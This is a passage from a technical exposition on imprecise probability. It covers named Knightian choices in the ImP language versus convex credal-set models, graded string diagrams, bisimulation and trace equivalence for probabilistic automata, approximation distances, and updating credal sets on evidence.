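Ignoring a₂ in the then-branch is an example of *regrading*, which replaces the grade of a matrix with another. ImP allows a regrading from γ to δ for every surjective stochastic map from δ to γ. A *stochastic map* assigns a distribution on γ to each element of δ. It is *surjective* if, for each element of γ, it sends some element of δ there with probability 1. The new matrix contains every old column, and any other columns are mixtures of old ones, so its credal set is the same.

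A modeller can therefore rename an unknown, swap its true and false values, add a name that nothing uses, or add a column that is a mixture of the others. Surjectivity rules out setting a₁ to true, which would delete a column. It also rules out merging a₁ and a₂ into one name, which would keep only the first and last columns of the second matrix. This would turn the gates example into the storm example and shrink the credal set.

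If two matrices without inputs have the same credal set, both are regradings of a third matrix whose columns are the vertices of that set. Every column of either matrix is a mixture of vertices, and every vertex occurs as a column because it isn't a mixture of other members of the set. Identifying matrices up to regrading therefore gives exactly the elements of CP. Liell-Cock and Staton stress that this recovers CP's sets but not its rule for sequencing.

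Regrading also explains how ImP escapes the collapse in which every nondeterministic choice equals a fair coin flip. Write x ⊕ₐ y for "x if a is true, otherwise y". The commuting law holds when both choices use the same name:

(s ⊕ₐ t) +½ (u ⊕ₐ v) = (s +½ u) ⊕ₐ (t +½ v).

Both sides have the columns ½s + ½u and ½t + ½v. The two idempotence equations also hold. But x ⊕ₐ y and y ⊕ₐ x have their columns in opposite orders, so they are equal only after we swap true and false for a. Liell-Cock and Staton write this regrading explicitly in the symmetry law.

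The derivation of the collapse started from (t ⊕ u) +½ (t ⊕ u) and swapped the options in the second half only. When both halves use the same named unknown a, the original expression has the columns t and u, while the altered one has ½t + ½u in both columns. Swapping true and false for a must change both halves together, so the derivation fails at this step.

### Why ImP's bounds are tighter than CP's

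Given a step f in ImP, let R(f) be the corresponding step in CP, which sends each input to the convex hull of its columns. The first main theorem of Liell-Cock and Staton compares two ways of composing f with a second step g. One can compose them in ImP and then forget the names, or forget the names first and compose in CP. The theorem says that

R(g ∘ f) ⊆ R(g) ∘ R(f),

where g ∘ f means "f and then g". In the language of category theory, R is an *op-lax functor*, a translation that preserves composition only up to this containment.

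The proof counts the choices available for the second step. Suppose f has m possible results and g has the grade ε. In ImP, the chooser picks one element of ε, which applies whichever result occurs. In CP, the chooser picks an element for each result, which gives a list of m elements of ε. Lists with all entries equal give the same columns as ImP, and every other list is an extra option for CP. CP's set is the hull of the columns from all the lists, so it contains ImP's set.

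In the courier example, f is the coin flip and g uses one name. ImP has two columns, and CP has the same four columns as the matrix for separate names. With ten intermediate results instead of two, one yes-or-no unknown would still give 2 columns in ImP but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists in CP, some of which might give the same column.

The same comparison applies to upper expectations. ImP averages the cost over the intermediate results for each fixed assignment, then takes the maximum over assignments. CP's backward calculation takes the maximum at each intermediate result before averaging. A maximum of averages is never larger than the average of the maxima, so the backward calculation still gives a valid upper bound for an ImP model, but the bound may be loose. To get the tight bound, the calculation must keep track of the names throughout.

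In an example, Liell-Cock and Staton score the shared-name program's outcomes as 0 for r, 10 for g and −10 for b. The expected score is exactly 0 in both columns. Their fast interval method ignores the connection between the two uses of a₁, so it returns the range from −5 to 5, as it would for the program with separate names.

ImP and CP agree if each intermediate result leads to a choice with its own name, because a single assignment then contains a separate choice for every result.

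### Why the names have to stay

ImP treats the programs "r if a is true, otherwise g" and "g if a is true, otherwise r" as different, even though they have the same credal set, the segment from r to g. The names might therefore seem unnecessary, and one might hope for a simpler model that equates the two programs.

The second main theorem rules this out. Suppose a translation from ImP into another model with the same grades preserves sequencing, pairing, branching and copying, and one can still recover the credal set of every program without inputs. Then the translation never makes two different ImP matrices equal. Liell-Cock and Staton call their theory *maximal* because adding another equation between programs of the same grade would mean losing either the credal sets or the rules for composing.

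The proof puts each program inside a larger one that also reveals the assignment. The larger program flips a fair coin. On heads it runs the original program, and on tails it reports the assignment as a new outcome, or *tag*. For the two programs above, the results are:

| | a true | a false |
|---|---|---|
| First program, with tags | ½r + ½"a is true" | ½g + ½"a is false" |
| Second program, with tags | ½g + ½"a is true" | ½r + ½"a is false" |

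Suppose a bet pays £1 if the outcome is r or "a is true". With the first program, its expected value is £1 if a is true and £0 if a is false, so it can be anything from £0 to £1. With the second, it is 50p in both cases. A model that equated the original programs would have to equate the larger ones too, but these have different credal sets.

In general, the column for assignment i becomes ½f(i) + ½tagᵢ. No other column gives tagᵢ a positive probability, so each column is a vertex of the credal set, and its tag identifies the assignment it came from. Removing the tag and doubling the other probabilities recovers f(i). So if two tagged programs have the same credal set, their original matrices agree in every column.

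The tag could also be the output of another component that depends on the same unknown. Engineers who share only a component's credal set therefore leave out information needed to combine it with that other component.

The theorem doesn't exclude models that give up one of its assumptions. CP, for instance, treats two components as equal if, for each input, some regrading makes them equal on that input, even if different inputs need different regradings. This preserves credal sets but loses commutativity.

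### When the smaller set is too small

"Tighter" in the first theorem is relative to CP and doesn't mean closer to the real system. Whether the smaller set is sound depends on what the unknown can react to.

In the factory with one broken machine, CP's lower bound on the chance of finding the fault dropped to 0 when the inspector's coin flip came first. When the fault's location has a single name, ImP gives exactly ½ regardless of the order of steps, which is correct if the machine broke last week.

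But suppose a saboteur watches the coin and then breaks a machine. The inspector may never find the fault, so CP's bound of 0 is correct and ImP's bound of ½ is unsound. A modeller can describe the saboteur in ImP by using one name for the choice after heads and another for the choice after tails. The four columns then give the inspector chances of 1, ½, ½ and 0, so the lower bound is 0. More generally, an unknown that can depend on an observation needs a separate name for each possible observation. With enough names, ImP reproduces CP's composite exactly, as in the proof of the first theorem.

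Using too many names is safer than using too few. If a modeller replaces a shared name with separate ones, every old column remains available because the separate names can still take the same value, so the bound can loosen but not tighten. Replacing separate names with a shared one removes columns and can make the bound unsound.

Names also prevent one of the leaks that affect oblivious schedulers. On Chen and colleagues' tape, skipping one choice shifted every later one, whereas a named choice always gets its own value. This assumes that the real system behaves the same way. If the chooser can count the earlier choices or see how long they took, the modeller has to add names for what the chooser can learn.

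Giving both pumps' failure probabilities the same name makes the probabilities equal, but the model still samples each failure independently. If a power cut can stop both pumps, the bound of 0.06 is therefore still unsound. The model has to sample the state of the power supply once and pass the result to both pumps.

The least obvious mistake concerns a fixed but unknown probability. Liell-Cock and Staton model a coin whose bias lies in a given range by making a Knightian choice between the two ends of the range, then flipping a coin with the chosen bias. This works for one flip, because mixing the two ends gives every bias in between, but it can fail if the same bias applies to several flips.

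The storm example's advice to give one physical unknown one name doesn't apply to the robot on loose gravel, even if its chance of success is the same for both moves. The storm is either there or not, whereas the robot's chance of success can take any value in its range. Using one name for both moves checks only the ends of that range, which gives an unsound upper bound of 0.42 on the probability of stopping in the middle, instead of 0.50. That model mixes good grip and bad grip, which isn't the same as mediocre grip once there are two moves. Using a separate name for each move gives 0.62, which is loose but sound, because the probability is then linear in each chance of success and its extremes lie at the ends of the ranges.

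### Drawing the names as wires

Engineers who work with wiring diagrams also need a way to draw the unknowns. *Graded String Diagrams with Applications in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Sarkis and Zanasi, 2025) develops diagrams for graded categories in general and applies them to imprecise probability. Each box has input wires on the left, output wires on the right, and *grading wires* at the bottom for the unknowns it uses. Putting boxes in sequence or side by side combines their grading wires. Regrading means attaching another diagram to the grading wires from below.

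For ordinary diagrams, two rows of boxes have the same meaning whether you read them by rows or by columns. In a graded diagram, the two readings list the grading wires in different orders, so they agree only after crossing some of these wires, which is a regrading. With disjoint sets of names, the order doesn't matter, so this regrading is unnecessary.

Sarkis and Zanasi use a version of ImP called *BImP*, in which all values are strings of bits. A step from *n* bits to *m* bits with *a* unknowns is a list of 2ᵃ matrices, one for each assignment of values to the unknowns. Each matrix has 2ⁿ columns and 2ᵐ rows. The grade is the number *a* instead of a set of names, and the position of a grading wire identifies the unknown. Regrading can reorder the wires or add unused ones, but it can't join two wires, just as ImP can't merge two names. If two boxes depend on the same unknown, the diagram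 has to produce its value once and copy the output wire.

The regradings in BImP are also more limited than those in ImP. They come from *injections*, functions that send different unknowns to different unknowns, and exclude stochastic maps that add mixtures of columns. Sarkis and Zanasi chose them because Liell-Cock and Staton observed that renaming and adding unused names are enough for their language.

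The main result for BImP is a complete set of equations. Two diagrams describe the same list of matrices exactly when these equations and the general rules for graded diagrams can turn one into the other. An earlier paper had found a complete set for circuits of bits with known probabilities. Sarkis and Zanasi add only one component, which outputs an unknown bit and has one grading wire, and one equation, which allows an unused unknown bit to be deleted. They derive the complete set from a general theorem that combines complete equations for the ordinary processes with complete equations for the grades, under some conditions on the grades. They also use these diagrams to interpret a small programming language with nondeterministic and probabilistic choice, and prove that independent steps commute and unused steps can be removed.

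The current version of the paper extends the CALCO 2025 version by allowing several types of wire and adding a method for erasing the grading wires. Erasing them identifies diagrams up to regrading, as the model that gave up hoisting does. Another new section uses grading wires for interventions on causal models. A diagram has a point where someone might set a variable by hand, and the models with and without the intervention are two regradings of that diagram.

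### Limits of the method

ImP covers only finite sets of outcomes, and its language has no recursion or unbounded loops. Liell-Cock and Staton explain that a program with an unbounded number of Knightian choices can have a credal set that isn't finitely generated, even if the program has only a few possible outcomes. They leave loops and infinite sets of outcomes for future work, along with functions that take other functions as inputs. It is also unknown how far their two theorems depend on allowing all surjective stochastic maps as regradings.

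Each Knightian name stands for one draw from an urn and can be used only once, so a program can't sample the same urn repeatedly and learn its proportions. ImP therefore has no exact model for the robot on gravel when the robot's chance of success is fixed but unknown. Liell-Cock and Staton contrast this with an existing notation in which the name stands for the urn itself. A program can draw from that urn many times, and it returns two copies of the ball after each draw, so earlier results carry information about later ones.

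In a large program, two engineers might choose the same name for different unknowns. The combined model could then link them by accident, which would be unsound. Liell-Cock and Staton address this with a small Haskell library, in which a program fails to compile if it runs two parts with the same name in sequence. The engineers then have to rename one of the unknowns. Automatic renaming would avoid the error, but it could also unlink two branches that share a name on purpose. The check can't detect when two engineers give different names to the same storm, but that mistake loosens the bound and leaves it sound.

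## Deciding when two systems are equivalent

Composing small models soon gives a large one. If each of ten robots can be on the near side, in the middle or on the far side of a road, they have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint positions. If the robots are identical and the requirement is that at most two are ever in the middle, only the number of robots in each position matters, which leaves 66 combinations. An engineer can check the smaller model instead if the two models are equivalent in a sense that preserves the requirement. An equivalence that is too strict merges few states and saves little work, but one that is too loose can merge a safe state with an unsafe one.

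### Probabilistic automata

The usual model for such comparisons is the *probabilistic automaton*, which Roberto Segala and Nancy Lynch introduced in 1994. *The Power of Convex Algebras* (Bonchi, Silva and Sokolova, 2017) defines it as a set of states, a set of labels, and transitions s →ᵃ μ. Each transition goes from a state s, by an action labelled a, to a distribution μ over states. A state may have several transitions with the same label, and the choice between them is nondeterministic.

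A scheduler makes the nondeterministic choices. In *Deciding Probabilistic Automata Weak Bisimulation in Polynomial Time*, Hermanns and Turrini (2012) define it as a function that takes the history of states and labels so far and returns a probability for each available transition. Any probability left over is the chance of stopping. The scheduler can therefore adapt to the history and choose at random.

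A *combined transition* describes one such coin flip. If s has transitions labelled a to μ₁, …, μₙ, then it has a combined transition labelled a to every mixture r₁·μ₁ + … + rₙ·μₙ. Only transitions with the same label can be mixed.

### Matching moves

A *bisimulation* is a relation R between states under which each of two related states can match the other's moves. Hermanns and Turrini describe it as a game. A challenger picks one of the two states and makes a move, and a defender must answer from the other state with a move with the same label. The two resulting distributions must also be related by Barr's construction, which means that some joint distribution on the pairs in R has them as its marginals. If R is an equivalence relation, this is the same as requiring both distributions to give the same probability to every equivalence class.

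The defender must answer with a single transition in a *strong* bisimulation, but may use a combined transition in a *convex* bisimulation, which Hermanns and Turrini call "strong probabilistic".

Suppose two depots, s and t, send parcels. A delivered parcel can be signed for and a lost one can't, so "delivered" and "lost" belong to different classes.

| Transition labelled "send" | Delivered | Lost | Available at s | Available at t |
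|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ₁ (courier A) | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| μ₂ (courier B) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| ½μ₁ + ½μ₂ (a coin decides) | 0.7 | 0.3 | No | Yes |

The depots s and t are not equivalent under strong bisimulation. If the challenger sends a parcel from t by the third transition, the defender needs a move from s that delivers with probability 0.7, but the only moves from s deliver with probability 0.9 or 0.5. Under convex bisimulation, s and t are equivalent because the defender can choose each courier with probability 0.5, which gives a delivery probability of 0.7.

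### What each relation preserves

For either depot, the chance of delivery is between 0.5 and 0.9. In general, both relations preserve the largest and smallest probabilities of ever reaching a labelled set of states, as long as related states carry the same labels (such as "crashed").

To see why, let Vₙ(s) be the largest chance of a crash within n steps from s. V₀ is 1 in crashed states and 0 elsewhere, so equivalent states have the same value. If Vₙ₋₁ is the same throughout each equivalence class, its expected value under a distribution depends only on the probabilities of the classes. Matching moves therefore give the same expected value, and mixing moves can't raise the maximum, so Vₙ is also the same throughout each class. Letting n grow extends the result to runs of any length, and the same argument works for minima.

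The same reasoning applies to every formula in *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL). An example is P≤₀.₀₁[eventually crashed], which holds in a state if the probability of a crash is at most 0.01 under every scheduler. Formulas can be nested, as in "with probability at least 0.9, the robot reaches a state from which the chance of a crash is at most 0.01". PCTL compares only the largest and smallest probabilities with thresholds, so states that are equivalent under either relation satisfy the same formulas.

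Strong bisimulation distinguishes pure choices from mixtures only within single steps. Suppose a system flips a coin, moves to one of two states depending on the result, and then chooses version a or b of a file. Both states offer the same choices, so strong bisimulation merges them, and the reduced system has no coin flip. In the original, a scheduler that never randomises can pick a after heads and b after tails, which gives a with probability ½. In the reduced system, such a scheduler gives a with probability 0 or 1. So strong bisimulation doesn't preserve the requirement that clients nearly always get the same version. For bounds on probabilities, convex bisimulation is usually the better choice, because it merges more states and preserves the same PCTL formulas.

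Two states can satisfy the same PCTL formulas without being bisimilar. The earlier credal sets A and B on three outcomes have the same bounds for every event but different upper expectations. Suppose one state chooses its transition distribution from the three vertices of A, another chooses from the vertices of B, and the process stays in whichever outcome it reaches. PCTL can't distinguish the two states, because the truth of every PCTL formula about them depends only on the bounds on events. Convex bisimulation does distinguish them, because the convex hulls of their transition distributions differ. The different upper expectations matter when another component's chance of failure depends on the outcome.

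Engineers need an equivalence that survives this kind of composition. Suppose that two automata run side by side, moving together on shared labels and separately on all others. When they move together to μ and ρ, the pair moves to the product μ × ρ. Now replace the first component with a bisimilar one. If ν matches μ, then ν × ρ matches μ × ρ. If the match is a mixture of ν₁ and ν₂, the pair can use the same weights, because

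(r·ν₁ + (1 − r)·ν₂) × ρ = r·(ν₁ × ρ) + (1 − r)·(ν₂ × ρ).

Parallel composition therefore preserves both relations, so an engineer can reduce each component before combining them. The scheduler of the combined system has access to the states of all components, so the system's bounds may be loose if the real components can't observe one another.

### Sets and convex sets again

*Coalgebra*, a general theory of systems that move from state to state, explains where the two relations come from. For each state and label, an automaton gives a set of distributions, which is empty if no move is possible. In coalgebra, two states are *behaviourally equivalent* if some map h into another system of the same type sends both to the same state and respects moves. A map h respects moves if, for every state s and label, applying h to the states in the distributions for s gives exactly the set of distributions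 for h(s).

If the sets of distributions are arbitrary, behavioural equivalence is strong bisimilarity. If we first replace each non-empty set with its convex hull, it is convex bisimilarity, a result that Bonchi and colleagues credit to a 2014 paper by Matteo Mio. One depot has a set of two distributions and the other has a set of three, but both sets have the same hull. Renaming states and then taking the hull gives the same set as taking the hull and then renaming, so any map that merges two states before we take hulls still works afterwards. Strongly bisimilar states are therefore convex bisimilar.

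Strong bisimilarity compares systems one move at a time, so it makes sense even though PD isn't a monad. The no-go theorem matters once we compare the distributions that result from several moves.

### Comparing beliefs

An observer who can't see which state a system is in may still know a probability distribution over its states, called a *belief state*. The *belief-state transformer* of an automaton has these distributions as its states. A distribution Σ pᵢ·sᵢ has a transition labelled *a* to Σ pᵢ·ξᵢ if each sᵢ has a combined transition labelled *a* to ξᵢ. Two distributions are *distribution bisimilar* if they are bisimilar in the ordinary sense as states of this transformer.

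Bonchi and colleagues wanted to derive this construction from the automaton instead of defining it by hand. The standard recipe would need a law DP ⇒ PD, which doesn't exist. They work instead with *convex algebras*, sets in which one can take weighted averages, and with the non-empty convex subsets of each algebra. The derivation has three steps:

1. Replace each non-empty set of moves with its convex hull.
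2. Extend the moves from states to distributions by averaging, as in a weighted Minkowski sum.
3. Forget the averaging operation, which leaves an ordinary transition system with distributions as states.

They prove that the result is exactly the belief-state transformer, and that forgetting the averages in step 3 doesn't change which distributions are equivalent.

One of their examples has a single label, which we can read as the tick of a clock. A machine under test may settle into working order, and if it doesn't, an operator can try again or switch it off.

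| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Start | x₀ → x₁ | y₀ → ½y₁ + ½y₂ |
| Under test | x₁ → ½x₁ + ½x₂, or x₁ → ½x₃ + ½x₂ | y₁ → ½y₁ + ½y₂, or y₁ → y₃ |
| Working | x₂ → x₂ | y₂ → y₂ |
| Off | No move from x₃ | No move from y₃ |

In the first system, the operator decides what to do about a failure before the coin lands. In the second, the coin lands first, and the operator decides only if the machine has failed to settle. Under distributivity, this difference in timing doesn't matter when only one side of the coin leads to a choice.

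Convex bisimulation nevertheless separates x₀ from y₀. Since x₀ always moves to x₁, x₀ and y₀ could be equivalent only if y₁ and y₂ were both equivalent to x₁, and so to each other. But y₁ and y₂ aren't equivalent, because only y₁ can switch off.

Distribution bisimulation relates x₀ to y₀ by relating x₁ to the mixture ½y₁ + ½y₂:

- If x₁ tries again, it moves to ½x₁ + ½x₂. The mixture answers with ¼y₁ + ¾y₂, which is half of itself plus half of y₂.
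- If x₁ plans to switch off, it moves to ½x₃ + ½x₂. The mixture answers with ½y₃ + ½y₂.

Repeating the first move gives ¼x₁ + ¾x₂, then ⅛x₁ + ⅞x₂, and so on, so a complete list of related distributions would be infinite. A *bisimulation up to congruence* avoids this by listing only some pairs and allowing every pair that follows from them by averaging and the usual rules for equality. Four pairs are enough here: x₀ with y₀, x₁ with ½y₁ + ½y₂, x₂ with y₂, and x₃ with y₃. Bonchi and colleagues use Ana Sokolova and Harald Woracek's theorem about convex algebras to prove that a finite list always exists for equivalent distributions of a finite automaton.

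Distribution bisimilarity doesn't preserve PCTL. For example, the formula "the next state is certain to be one from which the machine may be off a tick later" holds for x₀, because the machine may be off a tick after x₁. It fails for y₀, because the next state is y₂ half the time, and the machine can't be off a tick after y₂.

This definition's treatment of stopping is a more serious problem for verifiers. A distribution can move only if every state with positive probability can, so a machine off with probability 0.01 is equivalent to one off with probability 0.99, since neither distribution can move. This is the black-hole equation, which, according to Bonchi and colleagues, comes from the only uniform way to add a stopped state to every convex algebra, although any single algebra allows several. Other versions of distribution bisimilarity let a distribution move if *some* of its states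 can. An engineer who needs a bound on the chance of getting stuck should check which version a tool uses.

### Comparing sequences of labels

Some requirements, such as "after payment, the machine dispenses tea with probability at least 0.9", concern only sequences of labels, or *traces*. In *The Theory of Traces for Systems with Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination*, Bonchi, Sokolova and Vignudelli (2018) compute such probabilities by *determinisation*, which turns the automaton into one where every label leads to exactly one next state. The textbook method for nondeterministic automata uses sets of old states as the new states. Here the new states are convex sets of distributions over the old states plus a symbol ★ for being stuck.

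The set reached after following a trace determines an interval from the smallest to the largest probability of performing that trace. An ordinary state gives [1, 1] and ★ gives [0, 0]. Nondeterministic choices and coin flips combine the lower and upper ends of these intervals by the same rules as lower and upper expectations.

In the machine example, the first system has two possible distributions after two ticks, ½x₁ + ½x₂ and ½x₃ + ½x₂. It can tick again with probability 1 from the first distribution and ½ from the second, so the interval for three ticks is [½, 1]. The second system gives the same interval, and the two systems also agree on every longer trace.

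Two systems are *may trace equivalent* if their upper ends agree for every trace, *must trace equivalent* if their lower ends do, and *may-must trace equivalent* if both do. Bonchi and colleagues prove that either kind of bisimilarity implies all three equivalences. In *An Adequacy Theorem Between Mixed Powerdomains and Probabilistic Concurrency*, Neves (2025) proves a related match between set-based models and schedulers for concurrent programs.

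Two systems can have the same upper bound on a trace's probability but different lower bounds. In the main example from Bonchi and colleagues, one system moves by a to either of two distributions, from which b is possible with probability 1 or ½. The other can move by a to any of three distributions, with probabilities 1, ½ and ¼. The trace ab therefore has the interval [½, 1] in the first system and [¼, 1] in the second. The systems are may trace equivalent, but no bisimulation relates them. If b is a crash, replacing the first system with the second is safe for this trace because the maximum probability stays at 1, but if b is a delivery that someone has to guarantee, the replacement is unsafe because the minimum falls from ½ to ¼.

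Even may-must equivalent systems can differ on a requirement that covers several traces. We can picture Ong and Kozen's two automata as drinks machines. After payment, the first offers either tea or coffee, with probability ½ each, and the second offers both with probability ½ and otherwise nothing. Each single trace has the same probability for both machines, but a customer who would accept either drink always gets one from the first machine and only half the time from the second.

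If components synchronise on their shared labels, the largest probability of a single trace is the product of the largest probabilities for the components, and the same holds for the smallest. This kind of parallel composition therefore preserves trace equivalence, but relabelling doesn't. If we relabel both tea and coffee as "drink", the two machines perform "pay, then drink" with probabilities 1 and ½.

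### Approximate models

All these relations require exact equality, so they rarely hold between models built from measurements, for which a distance is more useful. For example, no bisimulation relates a depot that delivers with probability 0.9 to one that delivers with probability 0.899, though the two are interchangeable for most purposes.

Given a distance d between outcomes, the *Kantorovich distance* K(p, q) between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn p into q. More precisely, it is the minimum, over all joint distributions with marginals p and q, of the expected distance between the two components. If any two different outcomes are at distance 1, K(p, q) is the amount of probability that has to move, so the two depots are 0.001 apart.

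The *Hausdorff distance* extends this distance between distributions to credal sets. For credal sets S and T, it is the smallest ε such that every distribution in S is within ε of some distribution in T, and vice versa. Mio and Vignudelli combine the two distances to define their distance on CP.

The distance limits the error in an upper expectation. Suppose that a cost f changes by at most ℓ per unit of distance, so that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ·d(x, y). If S and T are at distance ε, then

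|U_S(f) − U_T(f)| ≤ ℓ·ε.

The proof starts with a distribution p in S that has the largest expected cost. Some q in T is within ε of p, and moving probability over an average distance of at most ε changes the expected cost by at most ℓ·ε. So U_T(f) is at least U_S(f) − ℓ·ε, and exchanging S and T gives the other half of the bound. The same bound holds for lower expectations. For credal sets, the bound can't be improved. A minimax argument, which relies on convexity, shows that some cost with ℓ = 1 has an error of exactly ε.

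The sets A and B have the same event bounds, but they are 1/15 apart when all outcomes are at distance 1 from each other. A payoff of £1, £0.67 or nothing, depending on the outcome, has an upper expectation of about £0.70 in A and £0.63 in B. No payoff between £0 and £1 gives a larger gap.

The error grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Suppose any two distinct states are at distance 1, each state's credal set is wrong by at most ε, and the final costs lie within a range of width r. When we calculate backwards from the final costs, each step adds an error of at most ε·r, and taking an upper expectation never enlarges the error from later steps. After n steps, the total error is therefore at most n·ε·r.

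For the robot with a £100 cost for stopping in the middle, the upper expectation was £60.40. If an engineer had recorded the lowest chance of success as 0.61 instead of 0.60, the calculation would have given £59.28, which is too low. The error bound for two moves is 2 × 0.01 × £100 = £2, and adding it gives £61.28, which is a sound upper bound again. An engineer can instead put the uncertainty into the model from the start. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) does this by giving a range for each error rate of a vision system.

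One can also derive these distances with equations. In the *quantitative algebra* of Radu Mardare, Prakash Panangaden and Gordon Plotkin, x =_ε y means that x and y are at most ε apart. Mio and Vignudelli add two rules to the equations of a convex semilattice. If x =_ε y and x′ =_δ y′, then:

- x ⊕ x′ and y ⊕ y′ are at most max(ε, δ) apart.
- x +ₚ x′ and y +ₚ y′ are at most p·ε + (1 − p)·δ apart.

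For example, if a and a′ are 0.1 apart, then a ⊕ b and a′ ⊕ b are at most 0.1 apart, and (a ⊕ b) +½ c and (a′ ⊕ b) +½ c are at most 0.05 apart. Mio and Vignudelli prove that this theory presents the monad together with its distance, just as the ordinary equations present CP. An engineer can therefore use the program's structure to bound the effect of changing one component, without computing any credal sets.

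### The cost of checking

For finite automata, the cost of deciding equivalence depends heavily on the relation:

| Relation | Known complexity |
|---|---|
| Strong bisimilarity | Polynomial time |
| Convex bisimilarity | Polynomial time |
| Weak probabilistic bisimilarity | Polynomial time |
| Distribution bisimilarity | Decidable |
| May, must and may-must trace equivalence | Undecidable |

The algorithms for bisimilarity use *partition refinement*. They begin by grouping states with the same labels, and split a group whenever one member has a move that another can't match. With n states there can be at most n − 1 splits. For convex bisimilarity, each test solves a small linear programming problem to find non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the mixture of the other state's moves gives each group the same probability as the move being matched. For the depots, the equation 0.9r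 + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.7 gives a weight of r = ½.

*Weak* relations ignore internal steps, such as a program's private bookkeeping, so they can shrink a model much further. The version without combined transitions isn't transitive, so after a series of reductions the final model may not be equivalent to the original. *Weak probabilistic bisimilarity* allows combined transitions and is transitive, and the standard composition operators preserve it. But a single matching move may contain any number of internal steps, and the only algorithm known before 2012 for deciding it took exponential time.

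Hermanns and Turrini found a polynomial-time algorithm by treating probability as a flow through the internal transitions. Suppose a program in state *t* repeatedly flips an internal coin. On heads it moves to a state that performs *a*, and on tails it returns to *t*. If *f* is the total flow through *t*, then *f* = 1 + ½*f*, so *f* = 2, and the flow that reaches the state performing *a* is ½ × 2 = 1. The program therefore performs *a* with probability 1, although there is no limit on the number of flips. Such equations are linear, so linear programming can find a matching move or show that none exists. *Cost Preserving Bisimulations for Probabilistic Automata* (2014) extends the method to automata whose transitions have costs, again in polynomial time.

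Bonchi and colleagues note that existing procedures based on convexity can decide distribution bisimilarity, and they hope their finite lists of pairs will lead to faster ones.

Trace equivalence is much harder to decide than bisimilarity. Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that no algorithm can tell, for every automaton with only probabilistic choices, whether it accepts some word with probability above ½. Given such an automaton, we can add a label "end" that only its accepting states can perform, then compare two systems. The first performs "end" with probability ½ after any word. The second begins with a nondeterministic choice between behaving like the first and running the automaton. The two are may trace equivalent exactly when the automaton accepts no word with probability above ½, so no algorithm can decide may trace equivalence in general. Similar constructions cover the other two versions.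 An engineer can still prove particular systems trace equivalent by finding a bisimulation, which is a stricter test, or by finding a suitable relation on the determinised system by hand.

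## Updating on evidence

The bound of 3.6% for the vehicle on the runway already took three sensor readings into account. With a single distribution, we do this using Bayes' rule. To find the probability of A given evidence B, we keep only the outcomes in which B holds and divide their probabilities by their total, so that P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). With a credal set, we must also choose how to update, because, as Caprio and colleagues point out, no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model.

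### Conditioning every distribution

Walley's *generalised Bayes rule* applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) defines the upper conditional probability of A given B as the largest value of P(A and B) / P(B) over all P in the set, and the lower one as the smallest. The rule is sound in the sense that if the true distribution is in the set, its conditional version is in the updated set.

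In an example from Liell-Cock and Staton, a family has a human child, who is a boy with probability ½, and a child adopted from another planet, whose sex is a Knightian choice. We learn that at least one child is a boy and ask for the probability that both are. It is ½ if the alien is a boy and 0 if the alien is a girl, so the answer is the interval from 0 to ½.

Checking these two vertices is enough because conditioning a mixture of two distributions gives a mixture of the conditioned distributions, though with different weights. An even mixture of the two cases gives 1/3 rather than 1/4, because the evidence is twice as likely if the alien is a boy.

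If some distribution gives the evidence probability zero, the rule divides by zero. Gong and Meng note that some statisticians apply the rule only when the evidence has a positive lower probability. In *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern (2014) drop the distributions that give the evidence probability zero and condition the rest, which Walley called the *regular extension*. This is reasonable because the evidence rules out the distributions they drop. Imp does the same, while noDice gives those distributions a result of 0, which can't affect the maximum it computes.

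Dropping distributions that give the evidence zero probability makes the result sensitive to tiny probabilities. Suppose that under one distribution a fire alarm sounds with probability 0.5, and a tenth of alarms are real fires. Under another, the alarm sounds with probability ε, and every alarm is a real fire. If ε is one in a billion, the upper probability of a fire given an alarm is 1. If ε is 0, we drop the second distribution and the upper probability is 0.1, so rounding a tiny ε down to zero gives an unsound bound.

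### Monty Hall with an unknown host

In the Monty Hall problem, let the player name door 1. If the car is there, the host can open door 2 or door 3. Let q be the unknown probability that he opens door 2. Now suppose he does open door 2. The car is behind door 1, and he opens door 2, with probability q/3. The car is behind door 3, and he opens door 2, with probability 1/3. So switching wins with probability

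(1/3) / (1/3 + q/3) = 1/(1 + q),

which can be anything from ½ to 1.

Before the host opens a door, switching wins with probability 2/3, whatever q is. If he opens door 3 instead, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − q), which also ranges from 1/2 to 1. For any single q, the chances after the two doors still average to 2/3 when weighted by how often he opens each door. If q is 1, for instance, he opens door 2 in two games out of three, and switching then wins half the time. In the remaining games he opens door 3, and switching always wins.

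Gong and Meng study the same calculation as a puzzle about three prisoners, and compare the generalised Bayes rule with two alternatives. *Dempster's rule* gets an upper probability of A given B by dividing the largest probability of "A and B" by the largest probability of B. The *Geometric rule* gets a lower probability by dividing the smallest probability of "A and B" by the smallest probability of B.

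| Method, after door 2 opens | Calculation | Chance that staying wins |
|---|---|---|
| Assume q = ½ | (1/6) / (1/2) | 1/3 |
| Generalised Bayes rule | q/(1 + q) for every q | 0 to ½ |
| Dempster's rule | (1/3) / (2/3) | ½ |
| Geometric rule | 0 / (1/3) | 0 |

The two rival rules give precise but unsound answers. By symmetry, Dempster's rule also gives ½ if the host opens door 3, so the chance that staying wins rises from 1/3 to ½ whichever door he opens. Someone who bets on these numbers is certain to lose. Before a door opens, they would pay 65p for a ticket that pays £1 if the car is not behind door 1. Afterwards, they would pay 45p for a ticket that pays £1 if the car is behind door 1. They spend £1.10 in total and collect £1 wherever the car is. Gong and Meng trace the mistake to two incompatible assumptions, that q is 1 if door 2 opens and that q is 0 if door 3 opens. The generalised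 Bayes rule can't lead to this kind of loss, because under each distribution the original probability is an average of the conditional ones.

### Evidence that widens the interval

Let X be a fair bit and Y an independent bit that is 1 with unknown probability b. Someone tells us only whether X and Y are equal. They are equal with probability ½ whatever b is, as in the matching game when the adversary goes first. Both are 1 with probability b/2, so if they are equal, X is 1 with probability b. If they differ, X is 1 with probability 1 − b. Since b can be anything from 0 to 1, either answer widens the probability that X is 1 from exactly ½ to the whole interval from 0 to 1, an effect called *dilation*.

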